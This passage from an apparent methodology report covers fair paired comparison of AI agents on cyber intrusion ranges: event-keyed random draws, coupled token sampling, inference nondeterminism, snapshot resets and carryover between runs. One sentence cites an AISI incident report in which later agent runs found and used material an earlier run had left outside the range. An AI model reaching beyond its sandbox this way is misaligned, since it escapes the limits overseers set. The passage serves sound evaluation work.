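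In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) divide the streams much further. Their disease-modelling framework, Starsim, has a separate stream for every decision, such as whether a person becomes infected or how long the infection lasts. At each time step, the program resets each stream to its starting state and jumps it forward once for every step so far. The numbers available at step 50 therefore do not depend on how many draws the program made in steps 1 to 49.

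Within a step, the program calls each stream at most once and gives every simulated person a numbered slot in the list of results. If the three people who need a draw have slots 0, 5 and 21, the program draws 22 numbers and uses the 1st, 6th and 22nd. Discarding the rest slows the program somewhat, but if a fourth person needs a draw in only one of the runs, the other three still get the same numbers in both.

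Event-keyed draws remove the dependence on order altogether. Each draw is a function of the seed and the identity of the event:

U = g(seed, event identity).

Here U is a number between 0 and 1, and g is a counter-based generator, a function that scrambles its inputs into a random-looking number without storing any state. The same inputs always give the same number, and different inputs give numbers that behave as if they were independent. In the two-person example, person 2's infection has the identity "infection, person 2" in both runs. If person 1 stays healthy, the program never generates the number for "incubation, person 1", and the numbers for all other events stay the same.

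On the range, the administrator's 10:10 login would depend only on the seed and on "login, administrator, 10:10", no matter how many attempts B had made by then. According to figures that Buffalo and colleagues cite, two such generators, Philox and Threefry, are respectively about half as fast as the widely used Mersenne Twister and about 5% faster than it. Both take negligible time compared with a call to a language model.

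### What alignment gained in disease models

Klein and colleagues measured the value of aligning random draws by running three disease models two ways. One version used a single central generator and started both sides of each comparison from the same seed. The other used Starsim's aligned draws. The table shows how many times more simulations the central generator needed to reach the same standard error.

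| Model and intervention | Measured outcome | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for bleeding after childbirth, 10% of mothers covered | Maternal deaths | 38 |
| The same treatment, 90% covered | Maternal deaths | 3 |
| Vaccine in a six-month epidemic, 5% covered | Infections | More than 10 |
| The same vaccine, 90% covered | Infections | About 1.2 |
| Continued circumcision programme against HIV, after 5 years | Infections averted | 24 |
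| The same programme, after 20 years | Infections averted | 2.3 |
| The same programme, after 50 years | Infections averted | 1.4 |

The gains are large when the intervention changes little and shrink as its effects spread. Treating 10% of mothers leaves most of the 100,000 simulated lives untouched, so the runs with and without treatment stay almost the same and their noise cancels. For births, which the treatment affects only indirectly, the factors were 14,000 and 1,800. After 50 years, the circumcision programme has affected nearly everyone in the model, so little still matches between the two runs.

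Two language models on an intrusion range are likely to be near the bottom of this table. They issue different commands from the start, and after an hour they may be working on different machines. Even similar agents diverge because language models sample their outputs randomly, which has no counterpart in these disease models.

Klein and colleagues also found that misalignment distorts individual pairs. A substantial number of the 500 HIV comparisons showed the circumcision programme causing infections when the runs used the central generator, but very few did with aligned draws, and a chain of events in the model could explain those few. Evaluators need the same kind of alignment when they read a pair of runs to find out why one agent did better. If the file server failed in only one run, they have to know whether that agent caused the failure.

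### Choosing what counts as the same event

Event-keyed draws require the programmer to decide when events in two runs are the same event. Buffalo and colleagues argue that this is a modelling decision that software cannot make automatically. In their example, a patient has a scheduled appointment at a clinic. In one run, an infectious worker, j, attends to the patient. In the other, j is absent and another worker, k, takes over, with the same risk of passing on the infection.

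The program could key the event to its time slot (the patient, day and appointment number), which gives the patient the same random draw in both runs, whoever the worker is. Or it could key the event to the pair of people, so that replacing worker j with k produces a new, unrelated draw. Keying to the slot assumes that workers are interchangeable once the model has accounted for factors such as protective equipment and length of contact. Keying to the pair allows for differences between workers that the model leaves out, but an appointment with k then has no counterpart in the run where j was present.

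The same question arises on a range when a simulated technician visits whichever machine most recently reported a problem and sometimes forgets to log out. Suppose that at 14:00 the technician visits the mail server in A's run and the web server in B's. If the key contains only the technician and the time, the technician forgets in both runs or in neither. If the key also includes the machine, the two outcomes are independent. Either key leaves each agent's own chances unchanged. The shorter key keeps more of the randomness common to both runs, and it makes sense if forgetting depends on the technician rather than the machine.

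Buffalo and colleagues give three rules for building keys:

- Separate events need separate keys. If the key for a daily infection draw leaves out the day, a person has the same luck every day of their life. On a range, a login key without a time or a number would make an employee log in at every opportunity or never.
- A key should contain nothing that changes as a result of what the program is comparing. A key that included the number of machines the agent had taken over would give the two agents different luck as soon as one pulled ahead. If defences should tighten as the intrusion spreads, that belongs in the probability of the event.
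- Names have to stay the same across runs. A program that numbers people as they are born gives the number 500 to different people if one run has more births, so Buffalo and colleagues derive a child's name from the parent's name and the order of birth.

*Common Random Numbers*, the documentation of another simulation framework, Vivarium, describes stable names built from characteristics that the modeller selects, such as a person's age, sex and time of entry into the simulation. On a range, process numbers and automatically assigned addresses cause the same trouble as birth numbers because they depend on what started first, so "second file server" is a safer name for a machine than its address.

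Sakib, whose simulated back office appears in the previous section, built each key from the tool an agent calls, the resource the tool acts on and a repeat index. The second attempt to refund order 17 therefore has the same key in every run, whatever the agent did in between, and a retry gets a fresh draw. Free text, such as search queries or the reason for a refund, is left out of the key, so an agent cannot change its draw by rewording a request. An early version attached faults to the position of the call in the run, so one additional lookup would have moved every later fault to a different call. Sakib lists this among the defects found during calibration.

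Two runs that share these draws can still differ. For example, if only one agent triggers a rate limit, only that agent's later calls fail until it has waited long enough. This difference belongs in the comparison because the agents' own choices produced it.

Intrusion ranges need a slightly different scheme because the agent types free-form commands and can reach the same service with several programs. The key should therefore describe the request that arrives at the service, rather than the command the agent typed. The keys proposed below are based on Sakib's approach, and each would be combined with the seed.

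| Event | Proposed key |
|---|---|
| Placing a password or weakness at the start | Kind of item, item number |
| Background login | Employee, number of the scheduled login |
| Scheduled service fault | Machine's role, service, ten-minute window |
| Random failure of an agent's request | Kind of request, machine's role, service, repeat index |

If an event needs several random numbers, such as one for whether a fault occurs and another for how long it lasts, each number can have its own label. The repeat index works best when requests are few and distinct. If a single command can open a thousand connections, the hundredth connection in one run has little relation to the hundredth in the other. A fault that affects every request to the service during a ten-minute window would be easier to match across runs.

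### Seeding simulators and real machines

A seed can control anything the range's program sets. This includes how many machines exist and how they connect, where the weaknesses and passwords are, what simulated users do and when, and which faults the program injects. In a simulator, that is the whole environment, because the machines exist only as data and all randomness comes from the program. In an emulated network, where real operating systems run in containers or virtual machines, much of the randomness comes from outside the program.

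CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is a simulator that the CAGE Challenge organisers use in competitions for automated network defence. Its enterprise scenario generator creates networks of varying size, with 3 to 10 user machines in the dynamic part of the scenario. The class documentation from CAGE Challenge lists an optional seed and describes a single random-number object for all of CybORG's internal randomness. Two agents with the same seed should get the same starting network, but their later events will probably diverge once one agent triggers more random draws than the other.

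*Beyond CAGE* (2022), which compares trained defence programs in CybORG, attributes much of the spread in their results to the seed, because it changed how the simulated intruder attacked and therefore how well decoys worked. The challenge organisers evaluated entries on one constant seed and got a much narrower spread, with 95% confidence intervals between ±0.59 and ±1.63 points of reward, but Δ then describes only that seed. *Beyond CAGE* also reports anecdotally that the programs' relative performance stayed consistent across seeds. If so, the seeds affected the programs in similar ways, and a paired comparison over many seeds would have kept the precision without limiting Δ to one seed.

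NetSecGame, another simulator, added seeds for individual runs in version 0.2.0. According to Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, an agent passes a seed when it resets the environment, and the seed is passed on to all internal random processes, including the assignment of network addresses. The server rejects a request for a randomised layout without a seed, so an evaluator can't lose the pairing by forgetting one. The announcement says the feature can be used to replay a run exactly and to compare agents under identical conditions. A central generator is enough for a replay, because the actions are the same. When two agents act differently, conditions stay identical only if later draws don't depend on the order in which draws are made, and the announcement doesn't describe any event keys.

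Evaluators have less control over randomness in emulated networks. Process scheduling, the operating system's choice of which program runs next, depends on the load on the physical machine and small differences in timing. Packets arrive in slightly different orders from run to run. Encryption keys and session tokens come from a source designed to be unpredictable. Most of this variation doesn't affect the score, but a step that depends on timing may work in one run and fail in the next, and an evaluator has to count that difference as noise.

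Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, describe an emulated office network of this kind. Its simulated users browse websites and open files through real software, with random delays between actions. Configuration files set how often each user acts and how much the timing varies. They call the result "reproducible yet stochastic" but describe no seed. Even a seeded schedule would not control what the software does by itself. In one of the team's four datasets, failed name lookups from browsers trying to send usage data to an outside service made up about 216,000 of 238,000 network flows.

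Fixing the seed in netem, Linux's network emulator, may not help a paired comparison. Netem can drop or corrupt packets at random, and since 2023 users have been able to set a seed that fixes which ones. In an example from Michel (2023), *tc*, seed 42424242 with a 10% loss rate always drops the 5th, 12th and 24th of 25 packets. Because the loss depends on the order of the packets, an agent that sends one more packet than its rival will lose different parts of the same exchange. Arch Linux's manual page, *NETEM(8)*, describes the seed only for loss and corruption, and control over delays is limited by the kernel's timer precision, according to the same page.

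On real machines, an evaluator can still give both runs most of the same planned events by deciding them in advance. Before the runs start, a program computes the event-keyed draws and writes a schedule. For instance, the administrator logs in to the second file server at minute 40, and the mail service is down from minute 55 to minute 62. The machines follow this schedule in both runs, so both agents face the same logins and outages, with small timing differences. Only events that depend on what the agent does still need a draw during the run.

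### Wall time or action count

The choice of clock for scheduling events changes the comparison. The most natural choice is wall time, the real time elapsed during the run, which Hürten and colleagues' simulated users follow through runs of three to five hours. On wall time, a slow model and a fast model meet the same event at different points in their work. Suppose A takes 30 seconds per action and B takes 75. When the administrator logs in at minute 40, A has finished 80 actions and B has finished 32. A may already be able to take advantage of the login, while B is still exploring the entry point.

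The draws are perfectly aligned in this case, but the shared event helps the two agents differently, which adds to the model-by-seed interaction. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the evaluator wants to know. On a real network, employees keep working while an intruder decides what to do, so a faster agent has an advantage. But an agent's speed also depends partly on the load on the model provider's servers that day, and a comparison on wall time includes that effect.

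Tying events to the agent's actions removes the effect of speed. If the administrator logs in after the 50th action, both agents have taken the same number of actions by then, even though A takes 25 minutes to reach that point and B takes more than an hour. Thinking time then doesn't count against a model, even if it reasons for ten minutes before every command.

Timing random events by action count also favors agents that pack more into each action. In C-CyberBattleSim's *Static Defenders*, after every action by the agent, each machine has a set chance of an event that starts or stops a service or changes a firewall rule. If that chance were 1%, for illustration, a machine would have a 63% chance of at least one such event over 100 actions and a 95% chance over 300. A scaffold that combines ten commands in a script would face far fewer random changes than one that sends them one at a time.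 Part of the difference between the two scaffolds' results would then come from how the range counts actions.

A simulated clock is a compromise. Each action could advance it by a fixed time that depends on the kind of action, and each token the model writes could add a little more. Long reasoning would then use up simulated time, but delays from a busy provider would not affect the result. Sakib uses a simple version in which the agent calls a "wait" tool to advance a simulated clock until a rate limit ends. Such a clock is easy to build in a full simulator. On an emulated network, real operating systems follow their own clocks, so the evaluator would have to pause every machine while the model generates its response, and hundreds of pauses might cause faults.

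None of these clocks is right for every comparison, so the definition of Δ should specify which one is used. Wall time best suits questions about how dangerous an agent would be on a live network, provided the evaluator records response times and checks whether the provider was unusually slow. A simulated clock probably gives a cleaner comparison between two versions of a scaffold around the same model.

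### The placebo check

Seeding mistakes are easy to miss because each run still looks normal. Buffalo and colleagues suggest testing for them with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still makes a random draw for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine protects them, but the answer is always no. Every outcome should therefore match the run without a vaccine. If anything differs, the extra draws have affected other events.

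For this test on a range, a script that issues a fixed list of commands works better than a language model, whose own sampling would make the runs differ. The evaluator can first run the script twice from the same seed. Any difference between the two records of background events comes from randomness that the seed does not control. The evaluator then adds a placebo to one run, such as a harmless request to a service that sometimes fails at random, and has the script ignore the reply. The placebo must use a random draw without changing anything that later events depend on, so it should not count towards a rate limit or leave a session open.

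A simulator with a central random number generator would pass the repeat run but should fail the placebo run, so an exact replay is not enough to show that two different agents would face the same events. Packet records from an emulated network will never match exactly, so the evaluator should compare the scheduled logins and faults and accept small differences in when the machines carried them out.

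Buffalo and colleagues caution that identical outcomes do not prove the draws are aligned. If a service has a 10% chance of failing, two unrelated draws give the same outcome 82% of the time, because both usually leave the service running. Recording each random number with the event that received it would reveal a shift in the draws immediately. Each placebo tests only the code it triggers, so a range with several kinds of random event needs several placebos.

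If the keys contain too much detail, hardly any event in one run has a counterpart in the other, and a paired comparison has no advantage over one on separate seeds. The placebo check still passes, because nothing is misaligned. An evaluator can find the problem in the same records by counting, for a few real pairs of runs, how many events in A's record have the same key as an event in B's.

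## Randomness in the language model itself

Event-keyed draws can give both agents the same logins and faults, but they don't affect the random choices each model makes as it writes. In the running illustration, those choices account for 24 of the 32 units of variance that remain after two agents share seeds. If the agents could share this randomness perfectly too, the variance would fall to 8 and the standard error would halve.

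### How a model picks its next token

To choose the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, which a program called the sampler converts into a probability before making the draw. The probability of token t is

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / (the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the first to about 0.66. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

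The sampler runs alongside the model, usually on a provider's server, and has its own random number generator, which the range's seed never reaches.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much results vary when the task stays the same. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all the spread came from the agents, the models and the servers behind them. With three runs of each combination, the weaker one came out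 ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of software-repair agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings was run ten times on every task. Within a single configuration, the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes through the tasks.

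Results on individual tasks were much less stable. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so the outcome changed between attempts on about 37% of tasks. Results from a range run with a handful of seeds are likely to vary more like results on a few such tasks than like an average over 500.

### Sharing the token draws

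An evaluator who controls the sampler can easily give two models the same random draws with the Gumbel-max method. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number from the Gumbel distribution, which mostly produces values between −1 and 3. It adds that number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. The sampler therefore picks each token with exactly that token's probability. To couple two models, the evaluator uses the same number for each token in both.

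In an invented example, two models choose among three words:

| Next word | Shared noise | A's probability | A's total | B's probability | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.4 | −0.72 |
| list | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| search | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.91 | 0.2 | −1.91 |

Both models pick "list" because the noise favours it in both, even though "read" is more likely under A. Over many draws, these two models would agree 88% of the time with shared noise and 36% with separate noise. Each model still picks each word as often as it would alone, so coupling does not bias the estimate of Δ.

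In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and on three quantized copies of the largest, which store its weights less precisely. Their main test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. On the college computer science questions, coupling required 40% fewer samples to compare the two smaller models with an error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

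The team also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models answered with only a final number, and HumanEval, where the answers are whole functions. Among Llama models, coupling helped on these two sets only when the models being compared were similar, such as the largest one and its 8-bit copy. Among Qwen models, it cut the number of samples needed by at least 10% for about 61% of pairs on GSM8K, 40% on the computer science questions and 32% on HumanEval.

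Coupling also changes how often one model beats another. Suppose A answers a yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time and B 60%. With separate draws, A alone is right in 20% of trials and B alone in 30%. With shared draws, A is never right alone, and B alone is right in 10% of trials. The difference in success rates is 10 points either way.

Sharing draws can also change rankings based on average win rates. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues used another model as a judge, the largest Llama model and its 8-bit copy tied for first with separate draws, but the full model ranked first alone with shared draws. Evaluators who count the seeds on which A beats B should therefore report what the two runs shared.

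### Why coupling should fade on a long run

All these tests used single answers, so the case against coupling on long agent runs is based on reasoning rather than direct measurement. Suppose two closely related models with shared noise pick the same token 99% of the time when the preceding text is identical. The chance that their outputs are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500, and a run on "The Last Ones" can use 100 million tokens.

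Eventually the agents issue different commands, and from then on the models compute their probabilities from different histories. The shared noise still favours the same token at the same position, but position 5,000 may be part of a file name in one run and part of a plan in the other. There is then no particular reason to expect a draw that helps one agent to help the other. Event keys can't fix this, because there is no natural way to match tokens between different histories.

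Models from different developers usually also divide text into tokens differently, so they have no common list of tokens to attach the noise to. Corvelo Benz and colleagues handled small mismatches within a family by sampling from the larger vocabulary and giving missing tokens a probability of zero. For larger mismatches, they suggest converting both models to work character by character, but warn that the approximations might change the models' relative performance.

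Results at temperature zero support the argument. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so two runs of the same model should stay identical for at least as long as a coupled pair of different models. Yet Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's greedy runs typically diverged at token 56, compared with token 5 at its usual temperature. Two greedy runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They first searched different places, and only one solved the task. Across the study, overall scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings.

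### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Greedy runs differ because a server doesn't always compute the same probabilities. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU routines, called kernels, may group additions differently for different batch sizes. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's score, which is enough to change the output when two tokens are nearly tied.

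For the 2025 blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the standard version took 26 seconds.

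Fixing the sampler's seed has the same weakness, because it repeats the noise but not the probabilities. *CoRun* (2026) reports that outputs can differ even when users fix both the seed and the sampling settings. Changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter responses. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, these effects are strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can redirect the whole chain of thought. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on the serving program SGLang changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 GSM8K problems.

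SGLang and vLLM, another program for serving models, now offer deterministic modes. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested them against a strict definition of determinism, which requires two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state to produce scores that match to the last bit, and therefore the same tokens.

On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every test, while SGLang's result depended on which attention kernels it used. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration had mismatches in all four test categories, including the reuse of stored computations from earlier text. That category matters for agents because they resend their growing history to the server at every step. A mismatch in the last bits often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but a long run has many points where one could change it.

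Deterministic serving is also slower. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual delay per token for the existing modes, and 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single deterministic request can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. On a range that follows wall time, any slowdown can change the agent's score. Evaluators with their own machines could instead follow *BlockLock* (2026), which keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size and shape for the runs being compared.

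A deterministic run is repeatable, but that does not make its score more representative. A run with sampler seed 7 is only one of the runs the agent could have produced, and a run with seed 8 may end differently. Exact replay is mainly useful for diagnosing failed runs and keeping coupled runs synchronized.

### Seeds at hosted providers

Hosted providers offer weaker control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting for its Chat Completions interface that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs if every other setting, including the prompt, is the same. But an agent's prompts stop matching across runs as soon as one reply or command output differs. The interface also returns a fingerprint of the server configuration, and a change in the fingerprint indicates that something behind the model has changed.

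According to Microsoft's *reproducible output* page, which covers the same models on Azure, the seed is a best-effort preview feature with no guarantee, and allowing longer outputs generally makes responses less deterministic. The seed is therefore poorly suited to agents that write at length.

Even this support may be shrinking. A user of OpenAI's community forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company's Responses interface has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is deprecated. The post is not an official OpenAI announcement.

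MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility*, the undated documentation of a benchmarking library, lists OpenAI's seeds as best-effort, Google's as supported and Anthropic's as not supported. "Supported" means that the library passes the seed to Google, without guaranteeing that the outputs will match. A seed also can't control hidden changes to the service. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and agent versions but note that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

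### Comparing scaffolds and comparing models

Coupling is most promising for comparing two scaffolds around one locally hosted model. The vocabulary and weights are the same, so with deterministic serving and the same sampler state, identical prompts produce identical replies. The runs stay identical until a prompt differs. New instructions or tool descriptions would make them differ from the start, but a new rule for compacting old text might leave them identical for hours. In the running illustration, if half of the sampling variance arises before the first compaction and the effects are additive, sharing draws would cancel 12 of the 24 units of sampling noise.

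The range must also return identical text for this to work. On an emulated network, a timestamp or process ID in a command's output can differ between runs, and the scaffold passes that text to the model. A simulator can avoid the problem by generating those values from the seed.

Two open models with the same vocabulary can also share random draws without extra computation. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses a form of Gumbel-max in its default sampler, so giving both models the same seed can be enough. The serving program has to keep a separate random stream for each request, or other users' requests will shift the draws. Even with shared draws, the two models' runs will probably diverge early.

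An outside evaluator usually can't make two closed models share token draws, because that would require their next-token probabilities or control over their samplers. A developer could couple two of its own checkpoints internally. When AISI compares Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, it can give them the same environment but not the same token draws.

### Greedy decoding and independent repeats

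Switching to greedy decoding to remove sampling noise changes the agent being measured. In one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, a larger model, solved 63.5% at its usual temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, so its lead over DeepSWE-preview grew from 32 points to 43. DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point at both settings, so greedy decoding changed Δ without making that model's score more precise.

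On a deterministic server, greedy decoding would make every repeat of a run identical, but the result would still depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on a seed with sampling. With greedy decoding, it will either succeed every time or fail every time, and a small change in the prompt's wording might reverse the result. Repeating the run can't average this luck out. It becomes part of the model-by-seed interaction, which only more seeds can reduce.

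Independent repeats are the usual remedy because they average out sampling noise, whatever its cause. They don't require access to the sampler or changes to each agent's normal settings. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about 9 passes through SWE-bench Verified per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, while a 1-point improvement would take 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need roughly 39 to 113 runs per combination to distinguish the agents on their single task.

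An evaluator should give each repeat its own sampler seed or leave the seed unset. Ten repeats with the same seed may begin with the same text and early commands, so they would provide less information than ten independent runs.

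## Resetting the range and ordering the runs

For a fair pair, the two agents must start on ranges in the same state as well as share a seed. Before the first action, both copies of the range need the same software, files, accounts, credentials and running services. Their clocks have to agree, and neither copy can contain traces of an earlier run. Both agents also need the same instructions, tools and budget. The seed controls only what the range's program sets, so much of the rest depends on how the evaluator resets the machines.

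### Rebuilding or restoring

An evaluator can reset a range by rebuilding it with scripts that install every machine from scratch, or by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved state of the machines. Some platforms combine the two methods. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes one such platform, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's Crate. Crate builds virtual machines from a description language and scripts, and operators can then take a snapshot of the finished network and return to it at any time.

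The same recipe can produce different ranges in different months. If it installs the latest version of a package, agent B may face a service that has been patched since agent A attacked it. Version labels don't always prevent this, because a label such as "python:3.12-bookworm" can refer to a different machine image after its publisher releases an update, according to *Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for AISI's evaluation software Inspect. Naming the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, fixes the exact version. *NICE* (2026) warns that range images and setup instructions tend to drift and break over time, and proposes recipes with pinned inputs and an automated test that the exercise still works.

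Even with a pinned recipe, machines don't start at exactly the same speed every time, so a service such as a database may still be loading when one agent begins but ready when the other does.

A snapshot avoids most of these differences because both agents start from the same stored data. A full snapshot saves memory as well as the disk, so running programs and open login sessions survive. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a system for agents that operate desktop software, pauses the virtual machine and saves memory and disk separately. Its team ran the machines without the virtual graphics card because they could not restore the card's state reliably.

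A partial snapshot can change the task. *Returning to Development States* (2026) froze a software-repair task partway through and gave new agents five attempts from each of three starting points. They solved it in four of five attempts from a full snapshot, but in none from a clean start or from a copy of the code changes alone, which left out a database the task required.

Evaluators sometimes accept partial resets to save time. *MCPWorld* (2025), a testbed for agents that use desktop applications, restores only each application's saved data because full snapshots are slow and resource-intensive. On an intrusion range, partial resets save too little time to be worthwhile because runs are long. Restoring all eight virtual machines on the network-defence testbed in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) took 35 to 90 seconds, a small fraction of a run of several hours.

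Sessions and licences saved in a snapshot can expire between runs. Suppose an evaluator saves a range on Monday with an administrator's session that lasts 48 hours. Agent A runs that afternoon and can use the session, but when Agent B runs on Thursday, the session expires as soon as the restored machines update their clocks. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) notes that GOAD, a public practice range, depends on Windows evaluation licences.

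Setting both copies to the same starting time solves the problem if it works on every machine in the range. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022) reports that this was hard on a range with about 2,000 virtual machines, which the team reset from in-memory snapshots. Windows machines without internet access did not synchronise reliably, and some clocks shifted so much that the team had to correct for the shifts when scoring. An evaluator who can't control the clocks can issue new credentials with the same lifetime just before each run.

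*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that copies of a snapshot may start with identical random number generators, so repeated runs from one snapshot may also share randomness that the evaluator did not intend them to share.

### Checking that two copies match

An evaluator can test a reset before any agent starts by making two copies and comparing them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) did this for a benchmark of simulated tasks. The team restored five clones of each saved state and compared their digests. All 108 distinct states passed. They then changed one field at a time in 15 states, for example by removing the last message, and the check caught all 45 changes. The check can't detect differences in anything the snapshot leaves out, because the digests leave it out too.

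Digests of whole disks won't work on emulated machines, which write logs and timestamps from the moment they start. A practical check for an intrusion range would compare only what could affect the result:

| Part of the starting state | What to compare between the two copies |
|---|---|
| Software | Package versions and image digests |
| Files and accounts | Digests of the files that matter to the task, user accounts and their permissions |
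| Services | Whether each service answers a real request |
| Network | Which machines can reach which others |
| Time | Clock differences and the time left on each credential |
| Shared resources | Contents of shared storage, queues and the agent's own notes |

The two copies could match and both be broken, so the evaluator also needs to confirm that the task works. A script can follow the intended route on a spare copy, which the evaluator then deletes. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents from different starting states, checks that the software can connect to each restored environment, that an agent can work there and that the scoring program returns a result. Every run then starts from an independent copy.

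### Carryover between runs

Carryover occurs when state that nobody reset after one run affects a later run. Suppose two agents share a partly cleaned range and A always goes first. On clean ranges, A would complete 2 more steps than B on average. But A leaves behind a working account that lets B complete 3 extra steps, so the measured difference (A minus B) averages −1 and B seems better. Running more pairs this way shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias, so the evaluator becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

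Randomising the order removes the bias only if each agent helps its successor equally. Suppose A's true lead is 2 steps, but the changes A leaves on the range give B 3 extra steps, while B's changes give A only 1. A then leads by 3 when it goes second and trails by 1 when it goes first, so its average lead is 1 instead of 2. Unequal carryover is likely because a stronger agent probably changes more of the range than a weaker one.

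Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, showed one way carryover can persist after a reset. They replayed fixed tool calls without a model, so agents' choices could not affect the results. Run A sent a local service a request to change a value, sometimes after a delay, and run B then began with its own task state reset. When the runs shared the service, A's change altered B's score in all 150 pairs with a delay. In the 50 pairs without one, B's setup overwrote the change.

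The effect disappeared when each run had its own storage on the service, when B ran first, or when the researchers waited for A's operation to finish, then restored the value and checked it before starting B. They chose the delays themselves, so the 75% rate doesn't measure how common carryover is. But on a range with shared services, if A queues a job that takes ten minutes and the evaluator resets the service after one minute, the job can undo the reset during B's run.

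Current tools' documentation covers resets better than unfinished operations. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed ten public evaluation protocols and found that eight explicitly document how they reset state or deliberately keep it. Six don't cover operations still running when scoring begins, and only three give explicit evidence that runs can count as separate trials. The documentation for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, explains the reset but doesn't cover unfinished operations. One person classified the protocols, and evaluators may have safeguards that they don't publish.

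Liu and colleagues describe range software that gives each run its own workspace and target machines, monitors whether the targets are ready and cleans up afterwards. AISI use Inspect Cyber, an extension of Inspect, for ranges that simulate company networks and critical infrastructure. Inspect gives each sample (one attempt at a task) its own sandbox and removes it when the task ends, unless someone interrupts or disables the cleanup. By default, Inspect also blocks agents from writing to folders on the host computer, where they could alter the configuration of later samples.

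Resetting the machines cannot undo changes made outside them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that snapshots that capture files, memory and running programs still leave out external state. AISI's *Incident Report* says that later runs on AISI's own ranges found and used things that an earlier run had left outside the range.

### Runs that compete for the same hardware

Two clean copies of the range can still affect each other if they run at the same time on one physical machine. An agent that starts a large scan may slow down the other agent's network. This interference biases the comparison if one agent uses more computing power than the other. It also tends to make one score fall as the other rises, which lowers the seed correlation.

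In *FOE-Dreamer*, eight copies of the testbed shared a cluster, and one type of action took between 2 and 6 seconds depending on the load. On an intrusion range, an agent that takes 20 seconds to generate each command would complete about 327 actions in two hours if each command ran for 2 seconds, but about 277 if each ran for 6. Simulated clocks and step limits reduce this effect, but a busy machine can also make services fail.

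Evaluators can reserve a fixed share of processor time and memory for each copy, or use separate machines of the same type and swap the machines between agents from pair to pair. AISI warns that too many simultaneous sandboxes can cause instability and failed evaluations. Inspect's default limit for Docker is two sandboxes per available processor, which may be too many for a range that runs heavy services.

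### Which run goes first

Conditions also change between runs. The provider of a hosted model may update it or serve it more slowly, and the range's disks may gradually fill up. Running all of A's attempts before B's makes these changes look like a difference between the agents.

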